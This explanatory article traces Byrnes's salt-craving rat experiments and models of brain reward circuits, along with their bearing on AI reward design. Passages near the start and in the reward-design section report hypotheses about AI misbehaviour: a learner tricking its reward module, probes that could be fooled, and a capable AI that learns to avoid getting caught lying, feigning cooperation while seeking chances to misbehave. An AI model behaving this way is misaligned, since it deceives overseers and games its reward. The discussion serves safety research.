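Evan Hubinger, lead author on the paper that introduced the term "inner alignment", commented that Byrnes's proposal was basically a form of relaxed adversarial training, the solution Hubinger favoured. In ordinary adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it not to. The relaxed version uses general descriptions of such inputs, because developers can't always construct them, and relies on tools that inspect the model's internal states. Both proposals therefore use information about an AI's internal states to train it. But relaxed adversarial training is mainly meant to prevent unacceptable behaviour, while Byrnes's module would encourage a desired goal.

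The module needs labels. The tongue provides excellent ones for salt, but no sensor detects whether a plan would be good for people. A designer would have to start from something measurable and hope that what the module learned about it extended correctly to new cases.

The learner may also work against the module. Byrnes illustrated this in 2022 with salivation. People can't salivate heavily just by deciding to, but imagining a salty cracker works a little. He described this as the learner tricking the module that controls salivation. Each time someone imagines the cracker and eats nothing, the module gets a signal that makes the trick less likely to work again. Byrnes thought the learner might still end up consistently in control. An AI could similarly learn to produce internal states that earn reward without having the goal its designers wanted.

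As an example of the problem, Byrnes's FAQ describes images generated to get the highest possible score from an image classifier. Without extra constraints, these images look like random static. Byrnes would expect a similarly meaningless result if a powerful agent tried just as hard to maximise the output of a learned concept reader.

Recent work has used a language model's internal states as a source of reward, though for a much narrower purpose. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. They collected the model's long answers to factual questions and had a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check the claims using web search. They then trained probes, small classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input, to reproduce Gemini's judgements.

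One pair of probes located claims in Gemma's answers and estimated whether they were false. When a claim looked false, the researchers asked Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. A second pair estimated whether the retraction or correction had dealt with the error, and the scores from this pair formed part of the reward in 360 steps of reinforcement learning.

The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but training alone contributed only 10 percentage points of that reduction. Another 35 points came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from resolving the errors. Using the probes to calculate rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for using Gemini with web search. Gemini also graded the final results, so any systematic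 errors in its grading could have affected both training and evaluation.

The trained model made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it had not simply become vaguer. Prasad and colleagues also found no sign that it had learned to fool the probes, but warned that longer training might change this.

The study shows that a probe can learn a fairly abstract concept and provide a useful reward. But the probes that calculated the reward read the internal states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed text written by the model being trained. The model being trained could therefore raise its reward only by changing what it wrote. This protects the probes from one kind of manipulation, but it also means the study did not test Byrnes's idea of rewarding a learner for what it is thinking. The study also did not test whether Gemma had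 come to value accuracy as a goal.

### Designing reward functions

Rewards that depend on an agent's thoughts have since become central to Byrnes's work on AI safety. In *Reward Function Design* he contrasts them with "behaviorist" rewards, which depend on an agent's visible actions and their results. If developers penalise an AI whenever they notice it lying, they are in practice penalising it for getting caught. Byrnes argues that the AI would then learn to avoid getting caught, and that a capable one would pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to misbehave.

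Byrnes believes that human social drives work differently. Someone may feel pleased on realising, an hour later, that a puzzling remark was a compliment, although nothing outside the person's head has changed. He uses spiders to explain how the brain could produce a reward from a thought. The genome can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for the knowledge that one is nearby and out of sight. If reward depended on the detector alone, closing your eyes would make you feel better. A learned predictor can extend the detector's response to the hidden spider, much as the salt learner responds to an expected taste as well as an actual one.

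Compassion also depends on when the brain corrects this kind of predictor. If the brain kept correcting it whenever no person was in sight, people would gradually stop caring about absent friends. Byrnes suggests that the brain updates the predictor only when a person is physically present, and keeps using it the rest of the time. The salt learner, by contrast, would lose its response if the animal often imagined salt without tasting any. An AI designer would also have to choose how often to correct such a module. Frequent correction makes the module harder to fool but may erase the concern the designer wanted. Rare correction preserves that concern, along with any mistakes in it.

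Byrnes doesn't claim to have a reward function that would make a powerful AI care about people. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be. He thinks neuroscience has a similar gap, because researchers who connect it with AI mostly study how the brain learns from rewards and pay little attention to the circuits that produce them.

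Adam Marblestone, a researcher who proposed in 2016 that evolution had equipped the brain with many specialised training signals, makes a similar case in an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*. He argues that AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but have barely explored which signals should drive learning. One of his examples is young songbirds, which memorise an older bird's song and then practise it. Their dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. The reward therefore depends on both what the bird has learned and the situation.

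Marblestone also cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain, which found a disproportionate share of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had put much of its detailed design into the steering subsystem. But the study doesn't show that the extra cell types produce rewards, or that these rewards depend on thoughts. Marblestone calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details" and thinks testing it properly would require very large brain-mapping projects. He would like researchers to compare the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts.

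The value of this programme for AI safety depends partly on what kind of AI people build. Byrnes expects developers to return to agents that learn mainly by reinforcement, though he says only a small group shares this view. Marblestone acknowledges that if large language models are enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. Byrnes likewise says in his FAQ that its argument mostly does not apply to today's language models, because they get most of their behaviour from imitating human writing.

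The boundary isn't sharp, because developers also train language models with reinforcement learning. Byrnes thinks his argument about "behaviorist" rewards would apply equally to future language models if their abilities came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* argued that reward design already matters for language models, because reinforcement learning selects among behaviours that imitation has made possible.

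The salt experiment itself has a weaker connection to these systems. A rat's steering subsystem issues rewards throughout its life, so a new bodily need can change what the rat wants from one day to the next. A language model usually receives rewards only during training. Developers could still use a concept reader to shape its behaviour then, as Prasad and colleagues did, but after release the model would have no reward circuit to respond to a new situation.

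## 2022 to 2026: a conflicting experiment and a revised explanation

When Byrnes reviewed his salt post in 2022, he thought it was still correct in spirit but listed several mistakes, some of them about anatomy. He now counted the whole telencephalon (the cortex and nearby structures, including the amygdala) and the cerebellum as the learning subsystem. He also moved the salt learner again, to a loop that connects the ventral striatum with the anterior insula, a part of the cortex. These changes barely affected the explanation, because the learner does the same job wherever it is.

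### Why rats gnaw a useless lever

A more serious mistake concerned the gnawing, which can't have been part of a plan to get salt because the lever did nothing. Byrnes's new explanation starts from the fact that, outside the laboratory, a rat gets salt water in its mouth by drinking it. If the rat's brain suddenly predicts something very good, the cause is probably whatever the rat is about to do. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem therefore boosts any action the rat has in mind at that moment. The 2013 rats had just seen the lever appear, and attending to it is the first step towards going over and nibbling it.

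Byrnes thought this left the rats' behaviour partly to chance, since different rats might have different things in mind. He mentioned a known difference between "sign-trackers", which approach the cue for a reward, and "goal-trackers", which go to where the reward will arrive. But Robinson and Berridge had tested 75% of their rats for this beforehand, using another lever that signalled a sugar pellet in a dish, and both types approached the salt lever equally. This is only mild evidence against Byrnes's explanation, because the brine went straight into the rats' mouths. There was no dish to go to, so the lever may have been the only thing worth attending to.

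Dayan and Berridge explain the uniformity more directly. In their view, a cue for something good triggers ready-made feeding behaviour, such as approaching and nibbling, while a cue for something bad triggers ready-made defensive behaviour. Evolution has already selected an action that usually works, so the animal doesn't have to search for one. But this behaviour is inflexible, and they think the rats would probably have kept approaching the sucrose lever even if that had got them less sucrose.

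### Thirsty rats that did not favour sugar water

Byrnes's review also mentioned experiments on incentive learning that seemed to contradict the salt result. Incentive learning means learning by direct experience how good an outcome is in a given bodily state. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, his 2024 replacement for the salt post, begins with this conflict.

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine let hungry rats press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then tested the rats when they were thirsty instead of hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats still tried both, but pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain.

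Other rats first had sessions without a lever or chain, in which they occasionally received pellets and sugar water. Some of these rats were hungry during the sessions and others were thirsty. In the later test, the rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. The rats that had drunk it only while hungry showed no such preference. Apparently, the rats had to drink sugar water while thirsty to learn that it is especially good in that state.

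Byrnes's 2020 explanation does not account for this. If an innate circuit rewards a salt-starved rat for expecting salt, a similar circuit should reward a thirsty rat for expecting a drink, and the rat should favour the lever immediately.

Robinson and Berridge had already noted conflicting results in 2013. In some earlier experiments, rats failed to work for salt during their first salt shortage until they had tasted it again. The difference between salt and sugar water therefore can't be the whole explanation. Robinson and Berridge suggested that their rats succeeded because they had a distinctive cue that could itself become attractive.

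### Two routes from a bodily need to an action

Byrnes's 2024 explanation depends on two kinds of prediction that the brain learns. A visceral prediction is a forecast of one specific bodily event, such as tasting salt. A valence prediction is a single overall estimate of how attractive a thought or plan will be. Either kind can lead to revaluation, which is a change in how an animal treats a cue or action after its bodily state changes.

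The learned route uses the valence prediction. A rat that drinks sugar water while thirsty learns that the combination of thirst and sugar water is good. Later, while hungry, it learns that the lever produces sugar water. When it is thirsty again and thinks of pressing the lever, the thought includes both the thirst and the sugar water, so the valence prediction is high and the rat presses. A rat that has never drunk sugar water while thirsty has no such prediction.

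The innate route uses a visceral prediction and requires no experience of the bodily state. Byrnes preferred a similar explanation in 2020. In that explanation, the lever always triggers the same prediction of a salty taste, and an innate rule in the steering subsystem makes the response to that prediction positive when the body needs salt.

Neither experiment gave the untrained rats the experience the learned route needs. Byrnes concludes that a forecast of salt reached the steering subsystem in the 2013 experiment, but no useful forecast of a drink reached it when the thirsty rats thought about the lever. The thirsty rats' brains contained the necessary information, but the inborn rule about thirst was in one subsystem and the knowledge that the lever led to sugar water was in the other.

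### Why a few seconds might matter

Byrnes's main suggestion is that timing explains why one forecast got through and the other did not. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the brine arrived as it retracted. He counts this as no delay because the rat's situation just before the brine arrived was much like when the lever first appeared. In Dickinson and Balleine's experiment, the rat had to press the lever, walk to the magazine where the drink was delivered, open a flap and start drinking.

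Byrnes proposes that visceral predictions fade quickly when time, distractions or extra steps come between a thought and its outcome, and that valence predictions fade much more slowly. For example, if a visceral prediction kept 20% of its strength at each intervening step and a valence prediction kept 90%, then after three steps the first would have 0.8% of its original strength and the second 73%. He thinks the difference makes sense because the brain devotes far more tissue to predicting valence than to any one visceral prediction.

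Balleine's first study of incentive learning, in 1992, provides the best evidence for this. Some rats learned to press a lever for food while hungry and were then tested while full. They pressed the lever often, as if still hungry, but did not go on to open the magazine flap. Rats trained while full and tested while hungry did the opposite, pressing slowly but opening the flap often. The flap was one step from the food and the lever was several steps away. The comparison is between two actions by the same rats, so differences between salt and sugar, or between groups of animals, can't explain the result. The smell of food at the flap might explain it, but according to Byrnes a more systematic study in 1995 confirmed that incentive learning matters less for almost immediate outcomes than for distant ones.

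In an experiment that Dickinson and Nicholas reported in 1983, rats pressed a lever more when short of salt, but apparently not to get salt. The result looks at first like counterevidence because the rats had to walk to the drink. In Byrnes's simplified description, a cage had salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For one group of rats, pressing the lever opened the salt-water door, and the other door opened by itself from time to time. For the other group, the arrangement was reversed. When the experimenters gave the rats a craving for salt, sealed the doors and disconnected the lever, both groups pressed it equally often. If the rats had been pressing to get salt, the group whose lever had opened the salt-water door should have pressed more.

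Byrnes thinks the cage made the rats expect salt, since they had always been in it when they drank salt water. This expectation made them generally eager to act, and the lever was an obvious thing to act on. The explanation fits the equal pressing, but it leaves unclear why the 2013 rats, which had also tasted brine in their cage, ignored the control lever. Perhaps the salt lever predicted brine so much better than the cage did that the cage alone created little expectation of salt.

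On holiday in Sicily, Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon, and he felt sick only when he got close enough to see it. Byrnes takes this to mean that the distant prospect of watermelon was still attractive and that only an immediate prospect could set off a forecast of nausea.

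In January 2026 Byrnes added that he had oversimplified. After Dickinson had tasted the watermelon again and gagged, even the distant thought of eating it would probably have made him feel sick. So some visceral predictions must reach further than the story suggests, at least in people. Perhaps the brain has several nausea predictors and some can train others. Byrnes still thinks that valence predictions reach further in general. But unless someone measures how far each prediction reaches, the theory can accommodate many results after the fact.

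One reader of the 2024 post also pointed out that the limit could have several explanations. Longer training should eventually extend a visceral predictor's reach if it is just slow to learn about earlier steps, but won't help if the predictor is too small to recognise a complicated plan.

### Could the rats have known already?

In 1996 Shipley and Colwill tried to reproduce the result with thirsty rats and weaker sugar water, but their rats favoured the sugar-water lever without any special experience. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result as Shipley and Colwill when they diluted their own sugar water, and suggested that weak sugar water tastes to a rat much like plain water. Any laboratory rat has drunk plain water when thirsty, so these rats already had the relevant experience.

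This supports the learned route, but it shows how easily experimenters can overlook something an animal has learned. Byrnes applies the same doubt to the 2013 experiment. The rats had probably been slightly short of salt now and then, and some of their food must have tasted slightly salty. They might have learned that salt is better when they need it, then applied this to a much stronger taste and a much greater need. He doesn't think this is the most likely explanation, but he thinks it's worth checking.

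If it were correct, Byrnes would lose the main evidence for his 2020 argument that the rats could not have learned the value of salt from past rewards. A learner such as MuZero could in principle do what the rats did if it had experienced a few mild salt shortages. The genome would still have to make salt taste better to a rat that needed it, but the experiment would no longer show that the genome can make a learner want something before the learner has found it rewarding.

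The results with thirsty rats make this reading less likely. Those rats had often drunk water when thirsty, but they did not generalize from that to concentrated sugar water. The 2013 rats would have had to generalize further, from faintly salty food to a brine that had disgusted them at least 50 times. Researchers could test this reading by raising rats on a diet that never leaves them even slightly short of sodium.

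### Where other models put the innate knowledge

Dayan and Berridge distinguish the two experiments differently. They describe planning as a search through a tree of possible futures, with an estimated value at the end of each branch. If a rat has tasted strong brine only when healthy, its tree has no branch that ends in "nice saltiness". They suggest that an animal choosing an action for its result may have to taste the outcome in its new state before it can update the tree. By contrast, it can recalculate the value of a Pavlovian cue from the current state of its body.

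Byrnes thinks the distinction between Pavlovian and instrumental learning matters more to the experimenter than to the rat. Opening a flap is as much an instrumental action as pressing a lever, but Balleine's rats needed incentive learning only for the lever. Dayan and Berridge could reply that the flap also signals that food is coming, so it may attract hungry rats the way the salt lever attracted salt-starved ones.

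A better test would leave a gap of several seconds between a Pavlovian cue and the brine. If healthy rats still learned to avoid the cue, the experimenters could then make them crave salt. The rats should keep avoiding the cue if Byrnes's timing idea is right, and approach it if the Pavlovian explanation is right.

Byrnes also objects to calling the salt result "model-based", as Dayan and Berridge do. He thinks the term covers two very different things. One is the world model in the cortex, which a person uses to predict that jumping into a lake will ruin their phone. The other is an inborn rule in the hypothalamus or brainstem, such as "if short of salt and expecting salt, issue positive valence", which doesn't predict anything. He also rejects the usual description of habits as "model-free", because he thinks the cortex uses its world model in all voluntary behaviour. This is partly a dispute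 about words, but calling the rats' behaviour model-based doesn't explain how they knew that salt had become good.

The *Reward Bases* model learns separate values and adds them up, weighting each by the body's current needs. When Millidge and colleagues simulated the 2013 experiment, the learner encountered either a salt lever or a juice lever at random over 100 trials, with a weight of −1 on salt. For the test, the researchers changed that weight to 0.5, which raised the salt lever's total value from about −1 to +0.5, while the juice lever's stayed at about +1.

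They chose 0.5 because it matched the rats' behaviour, so the simulation shows that the model can reproduce the reversal, but it doesn't predict the reversal's size. The innate knowledge is in the separate salt value, which they call "hardwired", and in the rule that sets the weights. They suggest that the hypothalamus could set each weight from the difference between the body's ideal and current levels of a substance.

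This is very similar to Byrnes's innate route, with the salt value as the visceral prediction and the weight as the steering subsystem's response. But *Reward Bases* has difficulty explaining the behavior of the thirsty rats. If they had learned a separate water value for the lever while hungry, the lever should have attracted them as soon as they became thirsty. Another version of the model learns little about a reward the animal doesn't currently need, which would explain why the rats had no preference. However, it wouldn't explain why earlier experience of drinking sugar water while thirsty helped, because the rats were still hungry, not thirsty, when they learned what the lever did.

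The neural evidence for the model is thin, and Millidge and colleagues call it preliminary. They reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from a single monkey that was expecting juice or banana. Seven neurons responded according to the type of reward as well as its value. This suggests that dopamine neurons can distinguish between rewards, but the recordings did not involve salt or a change in the monkey's needs.

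The proposed rule for setting the weights also conflicts with the fact that healthy rats find strong brine disgusting. If a rat had exactly the right amount of sodium, the rule would set the weight on salt to 0, making the brine neither good nor bad. Ben Smith, commenting on Byrnes's 2020 post, argued that a single signal for salt can't explain rats' preferences. Healthy rats like moderately salty water and dislike very salty water. Salt-starved rats like both but still prefer the moderately salty water, even though the saltier water would supply more of the salt they need.

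Smith's solution is to add up several signals. *Rat model*, a computational notebook, gives a version with two terms, one for the need for salt and one for avoiding too much of it. Suppose moderately salty water scores 1 for need and −0.5 for excess, and very salty water scores 2 and −3. With both weights at 1, the totals are +0.5 and −1. If a salt shortage doubles the weight on need, the totals become +1.5 and +1. Both are now attractive, but the moderately salty one still scores higher.

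The table compares where these accounts put the knowledge that salt is good when it is scarce.

| Account | What the rat learns | What is innate |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, main explanation | The lever means a salty taste is coming | A steering rule that makes this forecast attractive during a shortage |
| Byrnes, rival reading | Salt is better when the body needs it | The pleasant taste of salt during a shortage |
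| Dayan and Berridge | The lever leads to saltiness | A way for bodily state to change the cue's value, with the mechanism left open |
| Millidge and colleagues | How much salt follows the lever | A separate salt value and a rule for weighting it |
| Smith | How each solution scores for need and excess | Separate bodily signals for salt need and salt excess |

### Dopamine after a full meal

Later dopamine measurements don't clearly favour any of these models. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) trained hungry rats to expect a food pellet after a five-second tone. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens before and after a 30-minute break in which the rats got pellets, ordinary chow or nothing. After either kind of meal, the tone produced less dopamine the next time the rats heard it, before any new pairing with a pellet.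 Ordinary TD learning can't explain such a quick change.

But the drop was no larger after a meal of pellets than after chow. If the response to the tone had relied on a model of which food was coming, eating pellets should have lowered it more. The pellets themselves triggered as much dopamine release as before. After a few more pairings of tone and pellet, the response to the tone also returned to its earlier level, even though the rats had just eaten. Robke and colleagues conclude that dopamine follows a mixture of model-based and model-free rules, or that these concepts don't describe it well.

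The results show that a change in bodily state can quickly alter the response to a cue, as in the salt experiment. They don't distinguish between Byrnes's two routes, because adult rats have been both hungry and full many times before. The undiminished response to the pellets is also evidence against the version of *Reward Bases* in which need scales the dopamine signal, since a full rat should then respond less to food.

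### Why Byrnes deprecated the post

Byrnes published the replacement in 2024 and thanked Dickinson for "devastatingly criticizing" an early draft, which had a somewhat different thesis. He then marked the 2020 post as deprecated, writing that it had "some kernels of truth but also lots of mistakes and confusions", and directed readers to the new one. When a reader later asked whether the old post was still worth reading, he said he no longer recommended it.

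The notice links to the 2022 review, which lists the mistakes. Byrnes keeps the idea that an inborn rule responds to a learned forecast of salt in the replacement, though he is now less confident in it. He also no longer thinks revaluation experiments are one of the best ways to study the brain, because several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. He prefers studies that trace connections between neurons, or that test how stimulating or destroying particular neurons affects what the animal does.
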